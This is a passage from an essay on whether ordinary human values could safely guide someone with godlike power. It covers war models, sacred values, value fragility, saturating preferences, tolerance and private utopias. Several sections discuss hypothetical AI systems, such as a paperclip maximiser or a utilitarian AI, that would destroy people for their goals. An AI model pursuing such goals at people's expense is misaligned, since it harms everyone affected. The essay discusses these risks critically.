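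Choi and Bowles simulated 20 groups of 26 adults each. Each adult is either altruistic or not, and either parochial or tolerant, which makes four types. Only parochial altruists fight, because parochial non-altruists won't risk their lives for others. Each generation goes through these steps.

1. Each group meets another group. The chance that the meeting is hostile is 1 minus the product of the two groups' tolerant shares.
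2. A hostile meeting leads to war with a probability equal to the difference between the groups' shares of parochial altruists. Evenly matched groups avoid fighting.
3. In a war, 14 percent of the fighters on both sides die. If the stronger side wins, it also kills a share of the surviving losers equal to 2.5 times the difference in fighters' shares. Otherwise the war is a draw.
4. The winners' children fill the places of the dead.
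5. If the meeting was peaceful, tolerant people gain from each tolerant member of the other group.
6. People then share the benefits that altruists produce, have children in proportion to their success, and die. A quarter of the new generation moves to another group.

Suppose that in one group 50 percent are tolerant and 40 percent are parochial altruists, while in the other 90 percent are tolerant and 10 percent are parochial altruists. The chance that their meeting is hostile is 1 − 0.5 × 0.9, or 55 percent. A hostile meeting leads to war 30 percent of the time, so the overall chance of war is about 17 percent. If the stronger group wins, it kills three-quarters of the surviving losers.

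The simulated population spent most of its many thousands of generations in one of two conditions. In one, nearly everyone was tolerant and selfish, and there was little war. In the other, parochial altruists were the most common type, and war killed 3.6 percent of the population each generation. Choi and Bowles cite evidence that the real figure among early humans was more than three times as high, so the model doesn't depend on an unrealistic amount of killing. In the model, neither altruism nor parochialism could survive without the other.

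A simulation shows only that something could have happened. The model leaves out other ways altruism might have evolved. It also treats moral character as a simple inherited trait, while real people tolerate some outsiders and are hostile to others. In experiments, most people who harmed a rival group did so only when they had no other way to help their own.

In the model, wars were less frequent once parochial altruists had become common everywhere, because most groups were about equally strong, not because they felt goodwill towards each other. The model implies that if one group had gained an overwhelming advantage, the same brave and generous people would have wiped out their neighbours.

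### Stakes that people refuse to divide

Modern states usually bargain before they fight, and the political scientist James Fearon asked in 1995 why they don't always reach a deal. War destroys lives and wealth, so some agreement should leave both sides better off than fighting.

Suppose two equally strong sides dispute something worth 100 units, and war would cost each side 10. Each has a 50 percent chance of winning everything, so on average it expects to get

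0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40

Neither side should accept less than 40, which limits the other to 60. Any split that gives each side at least 40 is at least as good for both as war, and if each gets more than 40, both do better than they would by fighting. If one side's chance of winning is *p*, its share can be anywhere from 100*p* − 10 to 100*p* + 10.

If the stake is instead a holy city that both sides consider indivisible, a peaceful settlement must give one side 100 and the other nothing. The side that gets nothing would do better to fight for an expected 40, so there is no longer a bargaining range, even though neither side is greedier or stronger than before.

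Moral importance can narrow the range of splits both sides would accept, even when the stake is divisible. If both sides come to value the stake at 1,000 and war still costs each of them 10, each expects 490 from fighting at even odds, so they will only accept splits between 49 and 51 percent. A little overconfidence is then enough to cause a war. If each side thinks it has a 52 percent chance of winning, each demands at least 51 percent, and they can't both get it. With the original stake of 100, peace would still have been possible even if each side thought it had a 60 percent chance.

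| Situation, with war costing each side 10 | Shares for side A that both would accept |
|---|---|
| Equal strength, divisible stake worth 100 | 40% to 60% |
| Equal strength, divisible stake worth 1,000 | 49% to 51% |
| Equal strength, indivisible stake worth 100 | None |
| A has a 95% chance of winning, indivisible stake worth 100 | 100% |

In the last row, the weaker side is better off surrendering. Sacred stakes can therefore lead to war when the two sides are about equally strong, and to oppression when one is much stronger.

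In principle, people can get around indivisibility. One side could keep the city and pay the other 50 units, or they could toss a coin for it, which would give each an expected 50 instead of 40. Fearon doubted that true indivisibility explains many wars, because states can usually find something else to trade. People can also share holy places. Six Christian denominations have long shared the Church of the Holy Sepulchre in Jerusalem under fixed rules, though their monks occasionally fight.

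But offers of payment can make matters worse. In 2007 Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran, Douglas Medin and Khalil Shikaki published experiments with about 600 Jewish settlers in the West Bank and Gaza and more than 1,200 Palestinians. They asked about *sacred values*, which people refuse to trade for any material benefit. Nearly half of the settlers said it was never permissible to give up part of the Land of Israel, however great the benefit. Each participant then read about a hypothetical peace deal that required giving up something sacred. Some deals offered only peace in return, some added money or another material benefit, and in others the enemy also gave up something it held sacred.

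Adding the material benefit made people who held the value sacred angrier or more supportive of violence against the deal. They seem to have taken it as a bribe. They were less hostile when the enemy also made a painful sacrifice, even one that brought them no material gain. So sacred values don't make peace impossible, but a negotiator who treats them as bargaining positions may make war more likely. The participants were judging imaginary deals, and some may have taken a harder line in an interview than they would on a real treaty. A leader may also call land sacred to get better terms.

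### A contest for status?

Doubts about sincerity extend beyond negotiation. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written for many years about the dangers of AI, finds human morality scary because he thinks that for most people it is a contest for status. Dai thinks only moral philosophers and a few others suspect their own moral beliefs may be mistaken and would like to reason their way to better ones, though many researchers assume this is true of people in general.

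He relies on Will Storr's book *The Status Game*, which argues that people display virtue to win the respect of their group. Storr cites a study of 11,672 organ donations in the United States, only 31 of them anonymous. Storr thinks evolution gave us a few vague instructions, such as to appear virtuous and to favour our own group, and each society invents the rest. People still experience the invented part as truth. When the writer Arthur Koestler became a communist in 1931, he felt that the whole universe had fallen into place and that every question had an answer.

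If Dai is right, giving people more power and better information would not make them more humane. A group that admires zeal would use its power to be more zealous. Dai also worries that people might ask an AI to make them more moral and mean by this that it should remove their remaining doubts. He has said that part of him is more afraid of many futures in which AI does what people want than of one in which it destroys all life.

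Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI safety, agreed that status shapes nearly everyone's morality, including that of the philosophers, whose group awards status for different things. But she thought people's real values are largely genetic, not set by competition for status, and that the morality they display is a pretence kept up for strategic reasons. One would find these real values by asking which goals would best explain a person's behaviour if he were acting rationally. She expected them to include some concern for other people's happiness, though much more for some people than for others. Dai answered that such concern had not stopped people from committing atrocities in the name of morality, and Kosoy accepted this.

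The evidence doesn't clearly favour either of them. People returned lost wallets when nobody was watching, which suggests some of their concern for others is real, but Storr would say they were seeking the approval of an imaginary audience. Browning's policemen fit Kosoy's theory fairly well, since many were sickened by the shooting and continued partly to keep their comrades' respect.

Even if Kosoy is right, the consequences could be good or bad. A ruler who no longer needed to impress anyone might stop persecuting heretics if he had only done it for show, but he might also stop giving to the poor for the same reason. Or he might keep seeking admiration, since the wish for it may itself be one of his real values. Kosoy's hopes for a good outcome depend partly on giving people private utopias, where their values would affect others less.

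### Moral overdrive

*The Evolutionary Stability of Moral Foundations* (Avataneo, Norman and Persico, 2025) uses a mathematical model to study why morality sometimes overrides every other consideration. The model covers five "foundations" of morality proposed by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. People meet at random and play simple games with two possible actions. Their payoffs determine how well they survive and reproduce, but they choose actions based on the sum of these payoffs and the moral satisfaction they get from certain outcomes. A morality is *stable* if no small group of newcomers with different values can do better than those who hold it.

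They define *moral overdrive* as a case where moral satisfaction can grow without limit while the morality remains stable. People who hold such a morality ignore their own survival when they decide what to do. Each of the five foundations can go into overdrive in at least one game, but no morality can do so in a game where it also improves on what purely self-interested players would have achieved.

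For example, suppose two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 5 and the other gets 0. Self-interested players both cheat. Now give one player some extra satisfaction *x* when both cooperate. Against a reliable partner, cooperating is worth 3 + *x* to her and cheating is worth 5, so she will cheat unless *x* is at least 2. But if *x* were 3, she would also keep cooperating with someone who cheated her nearly half the time. Such cheats would do better than she did and spread through the population, so the only stable value of *x* is 2.

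A useful morality has to be moderate, because others will exploit anyone who takes it too far. It can grow without limit only where selfish players could have reached the best outcome without it.

The result applies to games between two equals who can see each other's values. When that knowledge is imperfect, one version of the model has no stable morality for the example game. The model's definitions are also more benign than real life. For example, loyalty in the model ends when the other person behaves badly, and Avataneo and colleagues set aside unconditional loyalty, such as that of a loyal Nazi. They don't discuss rulers, but if the risk of exploitation is what keeps moral demands in proportion, a ruler whom nobody can exploit lacks that restraint and could pursue one principle to extremes without harm to himself.

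### Greed, fear and abolition

Many atrocities and wars have had little to do with morality. Leopold wanted rubber. The historian Thucydides reports that in 416 BC, Athenian envoys told the people of the island of Melos that justice applies only between equals, and that the strong do what they can. When Melos refused to submit, the Athenians killed its men and enslaved its women and children. Choi and Bowles themselves cite research that found natural disasters and periodic shortages to be the strongest correlates of war among foragers.

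Fear can also cause a war between people who have no moral disagreement. Suppose one of the two sides disputing 100 units expects its chance of winning to fall from 50 to 20 percent by next year. A deal next year would give it between 10 and 30 units, while fighting now would give it 40 on average. Its rival could promise never to use its future strength, but nobody could make it keep the promise. The declining side therefore attacks, even if both sides would have preferred a reliable peace.

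Moral conviction has also helped to end some of the worst oppression. In the 1790s, hundreds of thousands of people in Britain gave up sugar because slaves had grown it. Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807, and the navy spent decades hunting slave ships. The political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated that Britain's campaign against the trade cost it nearly 2 percent of its national income a year for sixty years. Most of the campaigners had never met the outsiders they were trying to help. Their refusal to compromise over human freedom looks much like the settlers' refusal to compromise over land.

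Moral conviction can also help people resist pressure from their own side. In a 2012 experiment by Nicholas Aramovich, Brad Lytle and Skitka, people who opposed torture faced a group that seemed unanimously in favour of it. Those who saw their opposition as moral were less likely to give in. A few more such people at Józefów might have made it easier for others to refuse.

The content of the abolitionists' beliefs mattered more than their certainty. Some of them killed for the cause. In 1856 John Brown and his followers dragged five pro-slavery settlers from their cabins in Kansas and hacked them to death. Others accepted bargains they found repugnant. When Britain freed the slaves in most of its colonies in the 1830s, it set aside £20 million for the owners and gave the slaves nothing. In 1862 President Lincoln offered to pay the slave states that had stayed in the Union to free their slaves,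 but they refused. The American Civil War killed around 700,000 people and freed about four million slaves, so even a war that moral conviction helped to cause may be better than the peace before it.

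## What would ordinary values do with godlike capability?

The abolitionists agreed that nobody should own another person, but they disagreed about what a perfect world would be like. Some were evangelicals who hoped for the kingdom of God on earth, and others were freethinkers who expected no such thing. None of them could build a perfect world, so they could work together without settling the question. People with godlike capability could build one, and they might then discover that they wanted incompatible futures, even if they had agreed about almost everything in daily life.

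### When the tails come apart

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander made this argument in *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life*, a 2018 post on his blog Slate Star Codex. He started by observing that people with strong arms usually have a strong grip, but the person with the strongest arm seldom has the strongest grip. Suppose arm strength and grip strength both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.9. Men whose arms are three standard deviations stronger than average will, on average, have a grip about 2.7 standard deviations stronger than average. That is still a very strong grip, but in a large enough crowd someone with a slightly weaker arm will have a stronger grip.

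Alexander thought happiness worked the same way. Scandinavians rate their lives most highly, Latin Americans report the most positive emotion, and Africans find the most meaning in life. Yet everyone agrees that a millionaire with a loving family is happier than a prisoner in constant pain. Children learn the word from clear cases like this, so two of them could learn slightly different concepts and not notice until asked whether Finns or Costa Ricans were happier. Guzey objected in *Contra Scott Alexander's "The Tails Coming Apart as Metaphor for Life"* that meaning and positive emotion conflict everywhere, not just at the extremes, because the most meaningful lives involve constant struggle. If he is right, people with different concepts of happiness should also disagree about fairly ordinary lives.

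Alexander thinks people learn morality from everyday cases too. Utilitarians, who think the right act is the one that produces the most happiness, agree with religious believers that people should give to charity and not steal from the poor. But he wrote that if each group pursued its principle as far as possible, the utilitarians would fill the universe with rats on heroin, while the believers would have everyone sing songs of praise inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone. These are caricatures that many utilitarians and believers would reject.

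Alexander also doubted that strength was the right comparison. The man with the strongest arm still has a good grip, but a believer would find the future with the rats abominable rather than second best. Alexander preferred a comparison with the map of the trains around San Francisco. All the lines follow the same route between Balboa Park and West Oakland, so a passenger can take any of them. After that, the Red Line goes to Richmond and the Green Line to Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map.

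Ben Hoffman replied in *Moral differences in mediocristan* (2018) that the two visions look very similar if one ignores the decorative details. Both do consist of minds in permanent rapture. But the believer thinks it matters a great deal whether the rapture has anything to do with God, so the similarity probably wouldn't satisfy him.

The lines can also diverge within one person. Alexander described his own moral sense as an urge to follow the Red and Green Lines at once, so either destination would feel wrong to him. A ruler who felt this way would have a reason to stop at West Oakland. One of Alexander's readers similarly recommended doing things that several moral systems consider good and ignoring any morality that seems to require destroying the universe. Another reader thought this was excellent advice for everyone now alive, since none of us could do otherwise, but saw a problem with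 it for anyone who could reshape the world.

### The fragility of value

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has long warned that AI could kill everyone, argued in his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile* that a future would contain almost nothing of worth unless it inherited human values in detail. He thought some of those values were so important that losing just one would ruin everything.

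Yudkowsky's first example is a mind with every human value except boredom, the dislike of repetition. It might find the best possible experience and replay it until the end of time. His second is a mind that wants to feel it is making a discovery or helping a friend but doesn't care whether it really is. It would live in a permanent illusion. His third is a mind that makes real discoveries but has no conscious experience, so nobody is there to enjoy them. He was unsure whether such a mind was possible.

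Yudkowsky also explained why a powerful mind would not simply notice what it was missing. Any intelligent being needs to do some exploring, because it might find something better than what it has. But humans want novelty for its own sake, which Yudkowsky thought was an accident of evolution. He thought most possible minds would explore only as long as it helped them find something better, and then repeat the best thing they had found.

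A typical person already dislikes repetition and has conscious experiences, so these examples alone give little reason to fear human rulers. But Yudkowsky has also suggested that much smaller differences would be disastrous. *An even deeper atheism* (2024), by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, quotes him as claiming that if one began to mutate an exact specification of worthwhile happiness, the value of the result would fall rapidly.

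The best argument Carlsmith had found for this is called *extremal Goodhart*, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who noticed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people rely on it to control something. Among wild fruits, sweetness is a fairly good guide to food value, so an animal that picks the sweetest fruit will eat well. But the sweetest substances a chemist can make have none. Similarly, two sets of values might agree about every option people have today. Someone who could choose from all physically possible worlds would pick the best one by his own values, but that world might be no better by the other set than one chosen at random.

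Carlsmith reports a reply from the researcher Katja Grace, who argues that one could just as well call human faces fragile, because a face without a nose hardly looks like a face. Yet programs that learn to draw faces from photographs almost never leave out the nose. So one must show that small but fatal errors are likely, not just that they are possible.

The economist Robin Hanson, in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), objected that the reasoning proves too much. Culture and natural selection will keep changing human values, so the same reasoning implies that future generations' lives would be worthless and that they would kill anyone weaker than themselves. Hanson also thought that joy was probably common among possible minds, and that a mind's training probably gives some indication of what it will want later.

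One of Hanson's readers answered that random changes to a car engine's blueprint will almost certainly ruin the engine, but a good engineer can change the design safely. That distinction may reassure us about future generations, if they change their values carefully. It is less reassuring about a ruler, because nobody designed his values and they came from his genes, his upbringing and the people he happened to meet.

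### Are most people paperclippers?

The standard example of a powerful mind with worthless goals is an imaginary AI that only wants to make as many paperclips as possible. It would turn people and eventually galaxies into paperclips without hating anyone. Carlsmith asked whether the reasoning behind this fear also makes most humans "paperclippers relative to each other". The argument from extreme search applies to any two sets of values that differ slightly, whether they belong to humans or machines.

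Carlsmith takes the question seriously, partly because some of his own friends would be content with a perfect illusion, or with repeating the best experience forever. If Yudkowsky is right, their values would ruin the future. He also points out that classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, and negative utilitarians, who only want to reduce suffering, read the same blogs and think in similar ways. Yet with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians would prefer it empty. Even classical utilitarians might disagree with each other about which kind of pleasure is best.

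Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, expects the first powerful AI systems to have many conflicting drives, so that their final goals will depend on how they happen to resolve the conflicts. Carlsmith thought this was also a fair description of human beings. Some people also disagree *because* they have the same kind of values, as when Bob wants everything for Bob and Sally wants everything for Sally.

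Someone who followed this reasoning to its conclusion would trust only himself with the future, and not even himself for long, because reading a book or falling in love might slightly change his values.

Carlsmith does not endorse that conclusion. He thinks a great many people would do far better than a paperclip maker, both by not killing everyone and by making the future a good place to live. He thinks one can avoid the conclusion by questioning its assumptions, or by adding a factual claim, such as that people's values would converge if they reflected for long enough. He also thinks much of the trouble comes from imagining anyone at all as dictator of the universe, so the problem is partly about the balance of power.

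### A thousand units and two goods

Whether a small difference in values is disastrous depends on how the things people value combine. Suppose a ruler has 1,000 units of resources, and can turn each unit into one unit of a good *x* or one unit of a good *y*. Perhaps *x* is pleasure and *y* is knowledge. He values *x* at 1 and *y* at 0.9, so his satisfaction is

*x* + 0.9*y*

Every unit he spends on *y* gives him 0.9 when he could have had 1, so he buys 1,000 units of *x* and no *y*.

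A subject with the opposite weights has a satisfaction of 0.9*x* + *y*. She would have spent everything on *y*, for a total of 1,000, but the ruler's choice still gives her 900. She loses only a tenth of what she could have had, even though she would have spent every unit differently.

Another subject gets nothing from pleasure or knowledge of the world unless he has some of both. His satisfaction is √(*xy*). The best split for him is 500 of each, which gives him a satisfaction of 500. Under this ruler he gets 1,000 of one and none of the other, so his satisfaction is zero.

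The table shows how much of their own best possible result each person gets, under this ruler and under one who needs both goods.

| Person's satisfaction | Ruler buys only *x* | Ruler buys 500 of each |
|---|---|---|
| *x* + 0.9*y* | 100% | 95% |
| 0.9*x* + *y* | 90% | 95% |
| √(*xy*) | 0% | 100% |

The ruler who buys only *x* values *y* almost as much, and he would still buy no *y* if he valued it at 0.999. Yudkowsky's examples involve a mind that lacks some human value altogether, but this ruler has both values and *y* still disappears from the world.

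Weaker technology would have prevented this. Suppose the ruler's methods always produce at least 400 units of each good, just as a farm that produces food also leaves some countryside to walk in. He will then choose 600 of *x* and 400 of *y*. The subject who needs both gets √(600 × 400), or about 490, which is 98 percent of his best result, so he might reasonably think the ruler shared his values. With godlike capability, the same disagreement leaves the subject with nothing.

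If the ruler and the subject both need a mixture of *x* and *y*, small differences in their values do little harm. Let the ruler's satisfaction be *x*^0.6 · *y*^0.4 and the subject's *x*^0.4 · *y*^0.6. The ruler buys 600 of *x* and 400 of *y*, which gives the subject 92 percent of the satisfaction he would get from his own best choice. At the other extreme, another subject might think *x* is evil, as Alexander's believer thinks of the rats. If each unit of *x* counts as −1 for her, the first ruler's choice is worth −1,000 to her, which is worse than an empty universe.

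The fragility argument is therefore strongest when the ruler adds everything up on a single scale and his subjects need a mixture. Ordinary ethics may be safer here than some philosophical theories, because most people value several things, and Alexander's discomfort at both ends of the line is probably common. A utilitarian is much more likely to think that enough of one good can make up for the complete absence of another. But surveys of what people consider important don't measure how they would trade one thing for another when they could have any amount of either.

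### How much is enough?

Preferences are *saturating* if each additional unit of resources satisfies them less than the one before, and *linear* if every unit adds the same amount. Most personal wants saturate. A second house adds less to a person's life than the first, and a thousandth adds almost nothing. The wish for as many happy people as possible may well be linear, because someone who holds it can value the billionth happy life as much as the first.

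As a simple case of saturation, let a ruler's satisfaction from *r* units be

*r* / (*r* + 1)

A ruler with diminishing returns might get half of all the satisfaction he could ever have from one unit of resources, and 90 percent from nine units. If he owns 1,000 units and gives away 500, his satisfaction falls from 99.9 to 99.8 percent, while a ruler with linear preferences would lose half of his satisfaction by giving away the same amount.

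Saturation can therefore lead even a mostly selfish ruler to provide for other people. Suppose he cares about everyone else's satisfaction only a hundredth as much as his own, and theirs follows the same formula. He does best by giving them about 90 of his 1,000 units, which brings them to almost 99 percent of their maximum satisfaction. If his own preferences were linear, he would give them nothing, since each unit would be worth 1 to him if he kept it and at most 0.01 if he gave it away.

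Carlsmith warned that it is convenient to assume people's selfish wishes will saturate, leaving the rest of the universe for their more impartial ones. Nobody has shown that this would happen. He also pointed out that if saturation solves the problem for humans, developers might be able to give AI systems saturating values too.

Some selfish wishes can never be fully satisfied. A ruler who wants to be richer than everyone else, or safe from every conceivable rival, can never be sure he has enough. Even when a ruler's wishes can be satisfied with plenty of resources left for others, those people may not be safe. A ruler who wants every heretic burned could achieve that with a tiny part of his wealth and still be generous to everyone else.

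Strong saturating preferences can also hide a weak linear one. Suppose the ruler gets a value of *r* / (*r* + 1) from spending *r* units of resources on himself, plus 0.001 for each unit he spends on something else, such as monuments to his god. With only five units, he spends them all on himself, because even the fifth adds about 0.03. With 1,000 units, he spends about 31 on himself and 969 on the monuments.

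So a wish the ruler had never acted on would determine what happened to 97 percent of everything. He and his friends might not even have known he had it. The wish could just as easily be to help strangers, and then a man who had never given to charity would become a great benefactor. Either way, his conduct as an ordinary citizen would have been a poor guide to what he would do with the universe.

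### An admirable ruler

Even if nobody's values match everyone else's, some people would surely make much better rulers than an optimiser that does not care about us at all. If a widely admired person gained godlike capability and the intelligence to use it well, and power did not make her selfish, she would still care about what other people enjoy. She would not abolish death metal, for example, even if she found it unbearable. An optimiser that only maximised paperclips would use the fans and their guitars as raw material. Things that a ruler does not value herself can survive because she cares about the people who value them.

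It doesn't take much concern to make a difference. Return to the ruler who buys only *x* and the subject who needs both goods. If the ruler gives the subject's satisfaction just a tenth of the weight he gives his own, he wants the highest value of

*x* + 0.9*y* + 0.1√(*xy*)

The ruler now buys about 854 of *x* and 146 of *y*. The subject gets 354, or 71 percent of his best result, up from nothing. The ruler gives up less than 1.5 percent of his own satisfaction. The parochial people in the Global Universalism Survey, who seem to value a stranger's welfare about a third as much as a friend's, easily exceed this level of concern.

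However, this example requires the ruler to care about what the subject actually wants, which is less common than affection. A ruler with the outlook of the missionaries in Canada's residential schools would instead supply more *x*, and perhaps tell the subject why *y* was unnecessary. The story of the admirable ruler also assumes that the right person gains power and that power does not change her, and the evidence gives reason to doubt both assumptions.

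### Tolerance

In *Being nicer than Clippy* (2024), whose title refers to the paperclip-making AI, Carlsmith argued that many people care about what others want, even when they think it worthless. His example came from an interview in which Yudkowsky asked the podcaster Lex Fridman to imagine being trapped inside a computer built by very slow aliens, whose society included something like factory farming. Yudkowsky assumed that Fridman was too nice to slaughter all the aliens to escape, and Fridman eventually agreed.

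A person who only wanted to arrange the universe's matter in the best possible way would have no scruple about killing the aliens, since he could probably find a better use for their atoms. Carlsmith points out that, in theory, utilitarians with enough power should likewise replace all living people with something that produces pleasure more efficiently. Most people would be horrified by this. Carlsmith thinks that being nice means counting the aliens' wish to live as a reason in itself not to kill them. But he doesn't think people's wishes are all that matters, partly because a ruler who served every wish equally would have to serve sadists too.

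Carlsmith then imagines a group of kind, law-abiding humans who spend their money on paperclips and keep them in neat stacks in their back yards. Their neighbours might find this a sad way to live, but a liberal society would leave them alone, as it does with stamp collectors and Mormons. He uses the term *meddling preferences* for wishes about what other people do within a space that is properly their own.

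Tolerance of this kind has limits. Parents may not torture their children, even in the privacy of their own home. Carlsmith noticed that when Yudkowsky wants people to feel that they should take over an alien world, he gives the aliens a cruel practice, such as eating their own children, rather than just making their civilisation dull. Most people apparently need to hear about a victim before they think force is justified.

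If ordinary ethics includes tolerance, a ruler could stay tolerant even after his other values became irreconcilable with everyone else's. A believer with godlike power could build his own jewelled cubes and let the utilitarians live elsewhere. But it is unclear how many people are this tolerant. Carlsmith attributes the attitude mainly to liberals, "on their current self-interpretation". In much of the world, large majorities condemn private conduct that harms nobody, and many of them would see a law against it as ordinary decency. Creighton suspected that his contemporaries tolerated one another only because no party could crush the rest. Carlsmith agrees that many of the practical benefits of tolerance depend on people having roughly comparable power, so a godlike ruler would have to value tolerance for its own sake.

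A reader of the essay on the forum LessWrong also pointed out that it is hard to say where people's boundaries lie. Parents decide what their children eat, send them to school and have them vaccinated. We distinguish this from abuse by judging which acts are harmful, so we can't avoid arguing about harm by talking about boundaries. He also thought that if a powerful AI enforced people's boundaries, everyone would learn to describe whatever they wanted as a boundary that someone else had violated.

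Another reader, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, listed reasons why some people think secure boundaries won't last. Future technology may make attack much easier than defence, just as invasive species can be much easier to release than to stop. People may also be able to create conscious minds on a home computer. Someone could then torture those minds in a back yard with no outward sign, and a tolerant ruler would have to choose between respecting privacy and protecting the victims.

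Tolerance also doesn't settle what should happen to resources that nobody owns yet. Carlsmith imagines the paperclip lovers becoming the richest and most powerful group by entirely honest means. They would leave everyone else secure and far richer than people are today, but they would turn nearly all the galaxies into paperclips. Carlsmith thinks this would be a catastrophic waste, though a very different sort of wrong from murder or invasion. He concludes that a good future also needs people who want love, joy and beauty, with enough power to preserve them.

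Dai gave a related reason for caution in the discussion of Carlsmith's essay, in reply to the suggestion that humanity should share the future with AI systems that have different values. He argued that our descendants might discover what was truly right after millions of years of study, but find that most of the universe had already been given away. They could always give more away later, but they might never get it back. Carlsmith answered that the programmers of a powerful AI could use the same argument to share nothing with the rest of humanity. Dai thought the cases differed, partly because programmers who did this would provoke conflict and partly because they should not trust themselves. He said that plenty of people in history had seemed idealistic until they had power and refused to give it up.

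### Could a godlike ruler leave the world alone?

A tolerant ruler might hope to use his power as little as possible. In 2008, after Hanson accused him of wanting to take over the world, Yudkowsky asked what Hanson would do with unlimited power if he was determined *not* to take over the world. This hypothetical power was perfectly precise and had no side effects.

If the ruler made the obvious choice and did nothing, everyone who is sick would stay sick, although he could cure them all without effort. Yudkowsky quoted an argument, traditionally attributed to the Greek philosopher Epicurus, that a god who is able to prevent evil but unwilling to do so is malevolent. He didn't take this to mean that doing nothing would be a crime. Murderers would still be responsible for their murders, and calling inaction a takeover would stretch the language. Yudkowsky thought that someone who did nothing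 for fear of destroying the world would have done the right thing, though not the best thing possible.

He also argued that unlimited power takes away most of a tyrant's excuses. An ordinary dictator can claim that he has to spy on people to prevent a rebellion, or that he would like to help but can't afford it. A ruler with unlimited power could not honestly claim either. He also could not use the limits of general rules as an excuse. Human laws are too imprecise to protect everyone else's freedom without also protecting Fred, who spends all day giving himself electric shocks. A ruler with perfect precision could make an exception for Fred, so whether Fred goes on shocking himself would be up to the ruler.

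Hanson suggested that he would take advice. Yudkowsky called this something of an evasion, since Hanson presumably had an opinion about what the advice should be. One reader doubted that any policy would look like restraint to everyone. If the ruler gave each person whatever they wanted, he would destroy the traditions and communities that depend on people not having it. If he built a single ideal society, he would anger everyone who wanted a different one. If he helped only a little, he would anger those who wanted more.

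A ruler with godlike power can still refrain from hurting anyone, but he can't stay neutral. By ordinary ethical standards, doing harm is generally more blameworthy than failing to help. This works well enough when each person can help only a few others, but it gives much less guidance to someone who could end every disease on earth. Even if he cures only those who ask, he must still decide what to do about a sick child whose parents refuse the cure.

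### Private utopias

Kosoy, the mathematician who thinks most people's real values are largely genetic, proposed a way to make such decisions less important. An AI that served everyone could build each person a private utopia, as isolated from the others as they wished. The AI could populate it with new people, and groups who agreed on how to live could share one. She thought humanity could expect at least this if it learned to control AI and agreed on a reasonable way to combine people's wishes, and that there might be something better.

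Her own utopia would be full of interesting events, some of them bad, because a world where nothing bad happened would be boring. Nobody would truly die, suffer eternal torture or have their mind permanently crippled, and happy endings would be more common than unhappy ones. She would have high status and play one of the leading roles. Two people cannot both have the same leading role, so separate worlds would avoid a conflict that no amount of wealth could settle. A believer and a utilitarian could also each have the future they wanted, as long as neither cared what the other did.

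Dai doubted this last condition, because he wasn't sure how people could keep competing for status in isolated worlds. Someone who strongly wanted to convert or defeat others might not want a utopia that none of them had to enter.

He also thought that private utopias might waste almost everything by a linear measure. He guessed, without having thought about it much, that the outcome would be about midway between a universe of paperclips and a perfect one *on a logarithmic scale*. If the paperclip universe is worth 1 and the perfect universe is worth a trillion, that midpoint is a million, which is a million times better than the paperclip universe but only a millionth of what was possible. Someone with linear preferences would be nearly as disappointed with it as with the paperclip universe.

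Kosoy was not persuaded, because she is not a utilitarian and thinks hardly anyone is. She said a utilitarian AI would probably kill her and everyone she loves to make room for minds that enjoyed themselves more. She would prefer even that to an AI that turned everything into paperclips, but if there were a decent chance of something better, she would regard the people building a utilitarian one as enemies. Dai answered that he was not a utilitarian either, but thought some view of that kind might turn out to be right. He didn't want to find out too late that humanity had thrown away nearly everything that mattered.

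People whose preferences saturate should find private utopias close to ideal, since each would have almost everything they could use. People with linear preferences care about how well the owners use the whole universe, and most owners would have no reason to use their share as efficiently as possible. The dispute between Kosoy and Dai is therefore partly about which kind of preferences people have, or ought to have.

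Dai's other worry was cruelty, which people can object to regardless of their preferences. An owner might create copies of his enemies and punish them, or populate his world with inferiors to dominate. Kosoy replied that her proposal would forbid owners from simulating people who already existed without their consent. Owners could still create low-status people to dominate. She admitted that this could be bad but said she would still choose it over paperclips.

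The people inside these private worlds would be as defenceless as the weak creatures Hume imagined. If eight billion people each owned a world, and even one owner in a thousand were cruel, there would be eight million cruel worlds, each of which might hold more people than the earth does now. A rule against creating people in order to mistreat them would help, but enforcing it would require someone with the power to inspect every world and overrule its owner.

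## Could people become fit to hold such power?

An inspector with the power to enter every private world and overrule its owner would need better values than many people now have. But values can change, and philosophers have placed hope in several ways they might improve. People revise their opinions as they learn more, whole societies have given up cruelties they once defended, and drugs might one day alter the feelings that make someone callous. Even a remedy that works, though, would protect people only if it reached those in power, and they might not want it.

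### What people would want if they knew more

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) describes what Yudkowsky thought a very powerful AI should do for humanity. It begins with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who hands Fred box A does what he asked but doesn't help him get the diamond. Fred's *volition*, in Yudkowsky's sense, is for box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

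A person's decision can differ from their volition because of a motive they reject, as well as because of ignorance. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says that someone has to stop Steve from hurting people. In fact, Fred hates Steve, but he believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow his own. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified at what he had planned. Yudkowsky therefore thinks Fred's volition does not include the murder.

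*Coherent extrapolated volition* extends this idea to everyone at once. The AI would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and "were more the people we wished we were". It would also predict how they would influence one another, since nobody grows up alone. It would act only where the resulting wishes agreed.

A strong, settled wish of 10 percent of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one of 60 percent, so agreement here does not mean a majority vote. The AI would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose it found that our distant future selves would probably place enormous value on cheesecake, for a reason nobody today could understand. Yudkowsky thought this might be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

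Two days after working out these rules, Yudkowsky decided that humanity should not be stuck with them, and he called his essay obsolete. In the revised version, the extrapolation is only a starting point, used mainly to find out what arrangement humanity would prefer instead.

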